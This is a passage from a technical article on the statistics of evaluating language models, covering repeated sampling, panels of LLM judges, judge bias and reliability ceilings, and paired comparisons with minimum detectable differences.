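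Repeated runs can help far more for one model than for another, even on the same benchmark. The job-search company Indeed measured how much step-by-step reasoning changed the accuracy of small open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On the mathematics questions, going from one run to five narrowed the interval for that change by only 3% for Gemma 3 12B, but by 54% for Qwen 3 8B. Gemma's gain from reasoning varied widely between questions but was stable from run to run, so extra runs added little. Qwen's change was small, and most of its variation came from the runs. The company recommends starting with three or five runs and using the results to decide whether to do more.

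Asking the same question repeatedly was a poor use of model calls in a test on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compared several ways of spending the same number of calls. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan, based on a 30-question pilot, that added new questions first. With the number of calls fixed, asking each question three times leaves room for only a third as many questions, which would raise the error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, if the second and third answers carried no information.

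Once all 200 questions were in use, the pilot-based plan spent its remaining calls on other wordings of the prompt. At larger budgets, its error fell to about half that of a plan that asked each question once in a single wording. Repeats would probably do less badly on open-ended prompts, where a model's answers can vary more than on multiple-choice questions.

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about repeated runs. They ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems at temperature 0.7, in English and Spanish, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings ordered at least one pair of models differently from the combined result of three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, but going from one run to three reduced the reported standard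 error by only about 5%.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit for rankings. The ranking from all three runs was treated as correct, so a single run supplied a third of the data it was judged against, and two runs supplied two-thirds. A ranking also counted as unstable if any of the 28 pairs among the eight models swapped places, even if the two models were nearly tied. Still, extra runs can make rankings much more stable while reducing the standard error only slightly. Every model faced the same problems in every run, so only new answers could change the order. The standard error also includes uncertainty from the choice of benchmark problems, which repeated answers don't reduce.

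*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) sampled 50 answers per prompt from four open models on four benchmarks. On MuSR, which has 756 reasoning problems, using 50 answers per problem instead of one random answer lowered the standard error by 22% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, it lowered the standard error by only about 10% to 35%, and the standard error with one answer was already below half a percentage point.

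The paper also reports the gap between the best and worst single runs. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was 2.3 points on the school word problems of GSM8K, about what 50 independent runs should produce. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 18.6 points, although the paper's standard errors imply a gap of about 3. Sampling alone can't plausibly explain such a large difference. Something else may have changed between runs, such as how many answers the scoring script could read, so the 18.6-point gap is weak evidence about sampling variance.

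### Fixed sets of prompts

Some evaluators care only about the prompts they have. A company may test a chatbot on its 80 most common customer requests, or a laboratory may want to know whether a model would score about the same if it reran a particular benchmark. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, so the first term of Miller's formula drops out, leaving E[σᵢ²]/(nK). For Llama on MT-Bench, again treating the residual as noise, the standard error would be 0.131 with one answer per prompt and 0.058 with five.

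This small standard error does not measure the uncertainty for other prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error* reports that the published intervals of several agent benchmarks, including PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, cover only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and recommends treating them as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

Even on a fixed set, an evaluator who can't repeat every prompt may benefit from repeating some. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, where the target is the pass rate over all 4,400 runs. If the five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact pass rate. But the evaluator can't tell this from single runs, because tasks with mixed results could have produced the same outcomes. The paper's bound implies that a valid 95% interval may still have to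 be about one percentage point wide on average.

Cheng and colleagues propose running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If few of the repeated tasks give two different results, the evaluator can justify a narrower interval for the whole set. They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. With 1,100 runs, their intervals were narrower on average in 15 of 16 model configurations than those from picking runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The published method handles only pass/fail results, so scores from 1 to 10 would need a different calculation.

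### Questions about a single prompt

An evaluator who wants to know how well a model writes one particular kind of letter needs more answers to the same prompt, because adding other prompts can't help. For Llama, the scores of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 1.17 points. Sampling five answers reduces the standard error for that prompt to 0.52 points, and estimating its expected score to within half a point at 95% confidence takes about 21 answers.

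As Haase and colleagues point out, a user who dislikes an answer may get a much better one by running the same prompt again instead of rewriting it.

Repeated answers can also reveal faults in the prompts. Zhang and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty for a given model by the share of correct answers, and compare this with how often the answers agree. If a capable model nearly always gives the same answer and it doesn't match the answer key, the key may be wrong. In GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions are thought to contain errors, 18 prompts fitted this pattern for Llama 3.1 70B. A manual check found that eight of them had a wrong key or an ambiguous question. Without a reference answer, evaluators can still see whether the answers agree, but they can't check them against a key.

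Many answers per prompt can also be the better choice when the metric compares distributions of ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) compares two simulated models that rate items such as offensive tweets, which have no single right rating because people legitimately disagree about them. The better model is the one whose average rating for each item is closer to the average human rating. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item sometimes gave more reproducible comparisons than using more items with fewer ratings each.

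This is consistent with Miller's formula, which applies to plain averages of scores. Homan and colleagues' main metric takes the absolute distance between two averages for each item, and noise increases the expected distance instead of cancelling out. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, model A's average matches the human average, and model B's is off by 0.3. With one rating from each model and one from a person, the expected distances are 1.13 for A and 1.15 for B, which are almost impossible to tell apart. With 100 ratings from each, they are 0.11 and 0.30.

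## Do more judges make the score more reliable?

Repeated calls to the same judge reduce judge noise but not judge bias. More calls to Llama 3.3 70B, for example, would not bring the high MT-Bench scores it gives Qwen closer to the scores Claude gives. Adding a different judge also reduces bias if the judges' biases differ.

Zhu and colleagues drew random subsets of their MT-Bench scores and checked how often the top model differed from the one that the full five-judge panel ranked first. With one randomly chosen judge, it differed in 51% of trials at five calls per prompt and still in about half at 50 calls. When the five judges took turns, increasing the calls from five to 50 per prompt cut the rate from 20% to 0.2%.

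The extra judge has to be a different model. When Anand ran one judge model through two providers, the variance of the disagreement between the two copies was only 1.4% to 5.0% of that between distinct current models.

### Using all of a judge's possible scores

AlpacaEval 2 uses the judge's preference probability instead of a sampled verdict, and evaluators can do the same with scores on a scale. Suppose a judge rates two notes to the neighbour from 1 to 5, with these invented probabilities for each score:

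| Note | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 5 | 3.95 |
| Formal | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 5 | 3.50 |

The notes tie if the evaluator takes the most likely score for each, but the friendly note scores 0.45 higher if the evaluator averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. When the judge writes nothing before the score, this weighted average equals the mean of unlimited calls at temperature 1, so one call is enough to remove the noise from sampling the score.

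G-Eval, a scoring method from 2023, used the average score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) systematically compared the average with the most likely score, using four judge models on MT-Bench and RewardBench. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judge scored RewardBench answers one at a time without writing an explanation, using the average instead of the most likely score raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

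Most of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the average score was higher for the right answer 72% of the time, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points gained.

The method works less well when the judge reasons before scoring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, because the written explanation had already narrowed the range of likely scores. A different explanation could have led to a different range, and the average from a single call misses that variation. An evaluator who wants the judge to reason therefore still needs several calls and a way to combine their scores.

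Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a method for pairwise comparisons with ties. A majority vote treats a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split alike, while their method uses the margin. If a judge votes for answer A a times and for answer B b times, the margin is

s = ½ ln( (a + 1) / (b + 1) )

The method gives A the weight exp(βs), B the weight exp(−βs) and a tie the weight exp(η), then divides each weight by their total to get probabilities. β sets how much the margin counts. η sets how readily the method declares a tie, and depends partly on how many tie votes the judge cast. The researchers fit these numbers to a small set of labelled comparisons. The method then picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, counting 1 for confusing a tie with a win and 2 for choosing the wrong winner. With β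 = 1 and η = 0, nine votes give:

| Votes for A and B | Probability of A | Probability of a tie | Probability of B | Expected error of "A" | Expected error of "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 9–0 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.78 |

The narrow split becomes a tie and the unanimous one a win for A.

With 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched the consensus of human raters on 60.7% of Chinese-to-English translation pairs, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. On pairs testing factual accuracy, the figures were 56.6% and 42.4%. Part of this advantage comes from human labels, which the majority vote did not have. The factual set also contains many ties, because the researchers counted two acceptable answers, or two unacceptable ones, as equally good. Settings fitted to translation usually worked poorly on the other tasks and vice versa,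 so an evaluator may need new human labels for each kind of task.

Some newer judges, called decision models, return probabilities instead of text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested eight of them, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) checked whether such probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance of being better are better about 70% of the time. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 0.019 for the best decision model, Jev 1.14, 0.087 for Claude Opus, and 0.132 for another model, Clef. In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to reproduce the spread of human ratings. A judge without such training gives an average of its own judgments, including any bias in them.

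### The ceiling for a single judge

Suppose two judges score models A and B on a very large number of prompts. One gives them averages of 7.5 and 7.0, and the other gives 6.0 and 6.5. The judges disagree about which model is better, and adding prompts would only make each judge's averages more precise.

Anand turned this observation into a limit on reliability. When every judge scores every model on the same prompts, anything that raises or lowers all models' scores equally cancels out of the comparison. What remains is variation that affects some models more than others. With n prompts, K judges and R calls per judge, the error variance of a model's average is

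σ_mp²/n + σ_mj²/K + σ_mpj²/(nK) + σ_e²/(nKR)

Here σ_mp² measures how much the models' relative scores change from prompt to prompt, and σ_mj² measures how much they change from judge to judge. σ_mpj² covers judges' disagreements about models on particular prompts, and σ_e² is the noise of a single call. Reliability is σ_m² / (σ_m² + error variance), where σ_m² is the variance between the models' true averages. A reliability of 1 would mean that error contributes nothing to the differences between models, and researchers often ask for at least 0.8.

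As n grows, every error term shrinks to zero except σ_mj²/K, which doesn't contain n. With one judge, reliability therefore approaches

σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mj²)

and can never exceed it. The algebra comes from educational testing, where examiners play the part of the judges. Anand's contribution was to measure the ceiling for benchmarks that use language models as judges.

The experiment covered 14 models, each with three prompt configurations, and treated the 42 combinations as separate models. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, plus prompts that Anand selected because models' scores on them differed widely. Nine judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. Six were current models, three each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The others were a deliberately weak model, an older one and the copy served by a second provider.

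| Source of prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

These are ceilings for one judge drawn from the group, so including poor judges lowers the ceiling. Anand treats the six current judges as the main result, since few people would choose the other three. With those six, only MT-Bench's ceiling is still below 0.8, and its 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value may be above 0.8.

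Putting Anand's MT-Bench estimates for the nine judges into the formula shows what more prompts and more judges would each achieve, with one call per judge and answer:

| Prompts | Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 30 | Unlimited | 0.82 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.81 |

Two judges on 30 prompts do about as well as one judge on 500. Anand reports that reaching 0.8 with 30 prompts would take 25 judges. The number is so high because 30 prompts limit the result to 0.82 however many judges are used, and each added judge helps less near that limit. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, the same estimates imply that about five judges would be enough. The result supports adding judges, but the number of prompts still matters.

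Anand also worked out the best way to divide a fixed number of calls on MT-Bench. The best split was 30 prompts and four judges for 120 calls, and 60 prompts and six judges for 360. For every total Anand examined, it was best to call each judge only once per prompt, because adding a judge reduces noise as much as repeating a call does and also averages out disagreement between judges.

The ceiling also depends on the tested models. If they are nearly equal, σ_m² is small, and the same disagreement between judges lowers the ceiling more. On MT-Bench, the prompt configurations accounted for over half of the variance between the 42 combinations. When Anand compared the 14 models themselves, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

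### Changing what the judges do

Better instructions can raise the ceiling without more judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench answers using the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. For the models, prompts and judges common to both versions, the single-judge ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. (This matches the figure for six current judges under the general rubric only by coincidence.) The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 on 30 prompts fell from 18 to three.

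That experiment changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so it can't show which of them helped. If most of the improvement came from the reference answers, an evaluator without them will see a smaller gain.

Pairwise comparison raised the ceiling much further. Anand compared 12 models with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. Four judges made each comparison twice in each order, and Anand averaged the two orders. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The wide range of models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, makes agreement easier, but the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the 2023 models.

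One likely reason is that judges use a scale differently even when they agree about quality. If one judge scores two answers 9 and 8 and another scores them 7 and 3, the gaps are 1 and 4 points, and pointwise scoring counts that difference as disagreement. In a pairwise comparison, both judges would choose the first answer. Anand attributes the low ceilings to pointwise scoring with a general rubric, not to the use of language models as judges.

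Pairwise comparison introduces position bias. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same judges saw it second. A model that would win half its comparisons in balanced order would therefore win about 54.3% when shown first and 45.7% when shown second. The shift is larger than the typical lead in the published win rates that Anand collected. It also varied between models, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so putting every tested model in the same position doesn't make the comparison fair. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results makes it fair but requires twice as many calls.

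Letting the judge declare a tie can also reduce position bias. Dadkhahi and colleagues used 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called equally good, and showed each judge every pair in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick a winner, it chose the translation shown first 385 times and the other 287 times. With ties allowed, the counts were 220 and 199, so the first position's lead shrank from 98 verdicts to 21. A Qwen model that had favoured the second position by 54 verdicts ended up within four of an even split. But the number of ties depends heavily on the instructions. Across three similar versions of the prompt, Gemini's share of ties ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%.

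### Three ways to share the calls

An evaluator with several judges and a limited number of calls must decide which judge scores which answer. Zhu and colleagues compared three plans for a panel of P judges. Every plan uses B judge calls for each of n prompts. As before, σβ² is the answer variance, σγ² is the variance in leniency between judges, and σε² is the residual variance.

If all P judges score every answer, their differences in leniency cancel, but each new answer uses up P calls. The model can write only B/P answers per prompt, so less of the answer variance averages out. Leaving aside the variance between prompts, the benchmark average has a variance of

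(Pσβ² + σε²) / (nB)

If one randomly chosen judge scores each answer, the model can write B answers per prompt. But chance may give the lenient judges more than their share, which adds σγ²:

(σβ² + σγ² + σε²) / (nB)

If the judges take turns, every call goes to a new answer and each judge makes the same number of calls, so leniency cancels as well:

(σβ² + σε²) / (nB)

This is never larger than either of the others. The table shows the resulting standard errors for two of the tested models, with 80 MT-Bench questions and five calls per question. It also includes the common practice of having one judge score everything, with that judge drawn at random from the five.

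| Plan | Answers per prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 5 | 0.712 | 0.661 |
| All five judges on each answer | 1 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| A random judge for each answer | 5 | 0.068 | 0.052 |
| Judges in rotation | 5 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

Using more than one judge matters far more than which of the three plans is chosen. The differences between the plans shrink further if the prompts are treated as a sample from a larger population, because prompt variance then adds the same amount to each plan's error variance. For Llama, the standard errors become 0.130, 0.125 and 0.120.

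Zhu and colleagues confirmed the predicted variances by drawing 5,000 random subsets of their data. At five calls per prompt, rotating judges instead of choosing them at random cut this part of the variance by 27% to 40%. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of trials with rotation, 27% with all judges on each answer, and 33% with random judges. The full panel scored its top two models, Gemini and GPT, only 0.03 points apart, so many of these errors were probably swaps between the two.

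Rotation works even with one call per prompt, as in the standard single-judge test. MT-Bench groups its 80 questions by category, so the evaluator shuffles them before giving 16 to each of the five judges. Otherwise, a judge that is harsh on poems could get all the writing questions. Rotation then cancels each judge's average leniency but leaves noise from how it scores particular prompts.

The comparison counts only judge calls. In the table, rotation needs five answers to every question, while having all judges score the same answer needs one. Using a single answer can be cheaper when answers cost much more than judging. Zhu and colleagues also note that equal turns may not be the cheapest plan when judges differ in price.

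### Three judges on a safety benchmark

On some benchmarks the judge contributes more uncertainty than the prompts do. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing analysed 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, the industry group that paid Messing's salary. Three judge models decided whether each answer was safe. They agreed that most were safe, and nearly all the variance came from the roughly 6% of answers that were borderline, such as refusals that might not go far enough.

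Differences in the judges' overall strictness explained 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements about particular answers explained 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording of the judging instructions explained 12.4%. The wording alone explained less than 0.5%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the judges' combined share stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual judge accounted for the large share.

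Messing then projected the standard error for other designs, using the same kind of formula as Anand.

| Design | Relative cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one wording, one call | 1 | baseline |
| Three judges, three wordings, one call | 9 | 49% lower |
| Three judges, five wordings, eight calls | 120 | a further 5% lower |

The last design makes thirteen times as many calls as the middle one for almost no benefit, because most of the extra calls repeat the same judge with the same wording. The 49% is a projection from estimated variances, and it counts differences between judges as error. That is right if any competent judge would have been acceptable, but an evaluator who cares only about the verdict of these three judges has less uncertainty to remove.

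A test on Chatbot Arena suggests that averaging makes verdicts more accurate as well as more stable. Messing used three judges, with five wordings each, on 4,676 comparisons in which a visitor had voted. When the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, the combined ratings agreed with the visitor 72.5% of the time, versus 67.0% for one judge with one wording. In pairwise comparison, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. The smaller gain fits Anand's finding that judges disagree less in pairwise comparisons, which leaves less to average out. But the combined ratings agreed with visitors more often than the combined pairwise verdicts did, so agreement between judges is not enough to choose a format. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more judges from that of more wordings.

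### Giving more calls to the uncertain answers

The adaptive method of Saha and colleagues first calls the judge the same number of times on every answer to estimate how much each answer's scores vary. Each later call goes to the answer with the largest ratio of estimated variance to number of calls so far. The method deliberately overestimates the variance so that it doesn't stop scoring an answer too early because a few scores happen to agree.

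Saha and colleagues compared their adaptive method with giving every answer an equal share of the calls, in a simulation that used 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2 and 30 stored ratings of each. When GPT-4.1 nano judged helpfulness with an average of 50 calls per answer, the largest error in any answer's mean score was 0.413 with equal shares and 0.265 with the adaptive method. With 100 calls per answer, the largest error with equal shares was still 0.291. Saha and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method needs about half as many calls for the same accuracy. Their results for two judges and four qualities support this in four of the eight cases. In the other four, the adaptive method with half the calls had a larger error than equal shares.

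The savings also begin only after an opening phase, which took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per answer. That is more than most evaluations use in total. When the researchers shortened this phase to about 11 calls per answer, the largest error stopped improving and the method lost its advantage. The method therefore suits large scoring jobs, such as building training data.

It also uses one judge, so the scores converge on that judge's average score. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different known prices and unknown noise levels. An evaluator can then weigh a few calls to an expensive, consistent judge against many calls to a cheap, noisy one. But a rule that considers only price and noise would favour a cheap judge that consistently scored every answer a point too high.

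### Biases that judges share

Averaging removes only the part of judges' biases that differs between them. Suppose each judge's bias has a variance of 1, and the biases of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average of K judges then has a bias variance of

r + (1 − r)/K

If the judges' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0, and averaging the scores of five judges cuts the variance to 0.2 of a single judge's. If r is 0.5, five judges cut it only to 0.6, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5. If every judge adds a point to long answers, the panel's scores for those answers are also a point too high, whether the judges take turns or all score the same answer.

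Judges from the same developer probably share more of their biases. In a test with five open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. A panel from one family can therefore look more reliable just because its members make the same mistakes. The formula for the ceiling doesn't account for shared biases either, since it measures disagreement and a shared bias produces none.

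Judges seem to share a bias toward longer answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.21 to 0.25 on the three public benchmarks, and length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between models. Some of this may not be bias, since longer answers may sometimes deserve the higher score. Specifying format and length in the prompts nearly eliminated the correlation in Anand's own set (−0.004), which adding judges with the same bias would not have done.

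A panel does dilute a model's preference for its own answers. The five judges in Zhu and colleagues' panel were also the five models under test. Together they put Gemini ahead of GPT by 0.03 points on MT-Bench, but the three judges that were neither Gemini nor GPT put Gemini ahead by 0.16. GPT's own scores favoured GPT by 0.47, which pulled the panel's average close to a tie. Leaving both models off the panel would avoid the problem for that pair, though judges trained on similar data may still share preferences.

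More judges can thus make a score more repeatable without making it much more accurate. Anand checked this on SummEval, where experts rated the summaries of 16 systems. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stopped improving well before the largest panel. Whatever the number of judges, their top three systems included only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 18.8% for random picks.

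## When is one model's lead larger than the noise?

Evaluators usually want to know whether one model is better than another, so they need the uncertainty of the gap between their scores. If both models answer the same prompts, evaluators can estimate the gap much more precisely than either score, because a hard prompt tends to lower both.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

In this invented example, two models answer six prompts once each, and one judge scores all twelve answers from 1 to 10.

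| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note to a neighbour | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Why the sky is blue, for a child | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Poem about a closed factory | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Three days in Lisbon | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Condolence letter | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Retirement speech | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| **Variance** | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Model A leads by one point. An unpaired analysis treats the two columns of scores as unrelated samples and adds their variances, so the lead has a standard error of √((2.8 + 4.8)/6), or 1.13. A paired analysis subtracts the scores prompt by prompt and uses only the variance of the differences, which reduces the standard error to √(0.8/6), or 0.37.

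The 95% interval for model A's lead runs from about −1.5 to 3.5 in the unpaired analysis and from 0.06 to 1.94 in the paired one. The paired interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, because it is based on six differences. Because the unpaired interval includes zero, the twelve scores support model A's lead only if the evaluator pairs them.

To see where the reduction comes from, let a and b be the distances of the two models' scores from their own means. The variance of the difference is the average of (a − b)², which expands to a² + b² − 2ab, so

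Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is the average of ab. It is positive when the models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Here it is 3.4, and 2.8 + 4.8 − 2 × 3.4 gives the 0.8 in the table. The correlation between the columns is 0.93, higher than it would be for most real pairs of models. Miller expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models and calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra data.

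In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied paired and unpaired sample-size formulas to 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard with answer keys. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts to detect the same gap.

### The smallest gap an evaluation can detect

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap that an evaluation can distinguish from noise at a stated confidence. It is often set at 1.96 standard errors, where an observed gap becomes statistically significant at the 5% level. But if the true gap is exactly that large, the observed gap will fall below the threshold half the time. Miller therefore also requires 80% power, meaning that the evaluation would detect a true gap of the stated size in 80% of repetitions. This adds 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 2.80.

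In an example from Kotawala, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points over 10,042 questions on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark. The difference was barely significant at the 5% level on one standard test, but detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. By this stricter standard, 11 of the 40 leaderboard comparisons were unresolved.

To calculate the difference in advance, an evaluator needs to know how pairing and repeated answers interact. The models sample their answers independently, so their chance deviations are uncorrelated, and the covariance comes entirely from the expected scores. With n prompts and K answers per prompt from each model, Miller's formula becomes

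Var(lead) = ( ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K ) / n

Here ω² measures how much the gap between the two expected scores changes from prompt to prompt, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within prompts.

Suppose two models both have the variances that Zhu and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, which are 0.882 between prompts and 1.368 within them if we treat the residual as noise. Suppose also that the two models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. Then ω² is 2 × 0.882 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.353. The table gives the results for 80 prompts and one fixed judge, in points on the 1-to-10 scale.

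| Design | Standard error of the lead | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per prompt | 0.237 | 0.66 |
| Unpaired, five answers | 0.170 | 0.48 |
| Paired, one answer | 0.197 | 0.55 |
| Paired, five answers | 0.106 | 0.30 |
| Paired, unlimited answers | 0.066 | 0.19 |

Using five answers per prompt instead of one reduces the standard error of the paired lead by 46%, compared with 28% for Llama's own mean. Pairing cuts the variance between prompts from 1.764 to 0.353 but leaves the variance within prompts at 2.736, so the share of the total variance that repeated answers can reduce rises from 61% to 89%. Repeated answers help more when the models are more similar, because ω² is smaller.

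Miller gives an example with 198 pass/fail prompts and a correlation of 0.5. He uses an ω² of 1/9 and calculates that sampling ten answers per prompt instead of one lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But a correlation of 0.5 gives an ω² of 1/12, and with that value the gap falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

### Measurements on real pairs of models

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the variance due to the choice of prompts (data noise) and the variance due to sampling answers (prediction noise) for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise.

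Wang illustrates the effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that automatic tests mark as passed or failed. A model that passes half of them has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or about 4 points. Multiplying by √2 for two models and by 1.96 for significance gives the 11 points in the first row.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
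| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Requiring 80% power would raise every gap in the last column by 43%. Pairing or averaging alone reduces the gap by three points, while using both reduces it by seven to nine, for the reason explained in the MT-Bench calculation.

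On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, the standard error from the choice of prompts was typically less than half the standard error from sampling answers. On the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large as the sampling error in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions from each run raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

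The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reading code, most of the noise was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature thus reduced the variance that can be removed by averaging repeated answers to each question, but increased the variance that remains, as in Miller's true/false example.

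An evaluator who measures the two parts from a few answers per prompt has to subtract the sampling noise left in each prompt's average, as in the earlier example of the three poems. When Wang skipped this correction with five answers per problem on MATH500, the estimates of data noise were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

As a quick check on pass/fail benchmarks with one answer per prompt, Wang found that the paired standard error of the gap between two models is roughly that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). At a pass rate of 50% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points is not significant. But Wang warns that one error bar per model cannot be right for every comparison. The gap between two versions of the same model may be much less noisy than the gap between either version and a third model.

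Even a tiny gap between two models becomes statistically significant when scores are averaged over enough answers. If one model has a 60% chance of passing each question and another has a 61% chance, an evaluator with enough answers can show that the second is better, but still has to decide whether one percentage point matters.

### What a judge adds to the comparison

All of Wang's data come from evaluations that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so the size of the gain on judged writing is untested. The formula still applies to judged scores, with judge noise counted in σ_A² and σ_B². A judge's leniency or harshness cancels if it affects both models equally, as in Anand's formula.

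A judge's preference for one model's style doesn't average out across prompts. If model A writes longer answers and the judge adds half a point for length, A's lead will be half a point too large on average. Adding prompts shrinks the standard error around this wrong value, which makes the false lead look more convincing.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested how often LLM judges' scores produce false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, probably because such a judge has so little noise that even a small bias is statistically significant. In one demonstration, the evaluators combined several judges and had two people score a random subset. The judges showed "substantial agreement" with people, yet their raw scores produced a highly significant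 difference that was false.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which corrects for the judge's bias by measuring it on a small sample that people have also scored. Suppose the judge gives model A a lead of 0.6 over 80 prompts. On the 25 prompts that people also scored, the judge's lead for A is 0.7 and the human lead is 0.2. The judge's lead is 0.5 too large on those prompts, so the corrected lead over all 80 is 0.1.

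The correction has its own uncertainty. If the gap between the judge's difference and the human difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 from prompt to prompt, estimating the bias from 25 prompts gives a standard error of 0.3, so a corrected lead of 0.1 is indistinguishable from zero. Arawjo's software does not compute a corrected result from fewer than 15 human labels. The method also needs a judge whose scores correlate reasonably well with human scores. Arawjo suggests a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

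An evaluator can check the procedure by running it on two sets of answers from the same model, where any lead must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test in its paired design. The test would not reveal a judge's preference for one model's style, since both sets share that style.

### Giving both models the same random numbers

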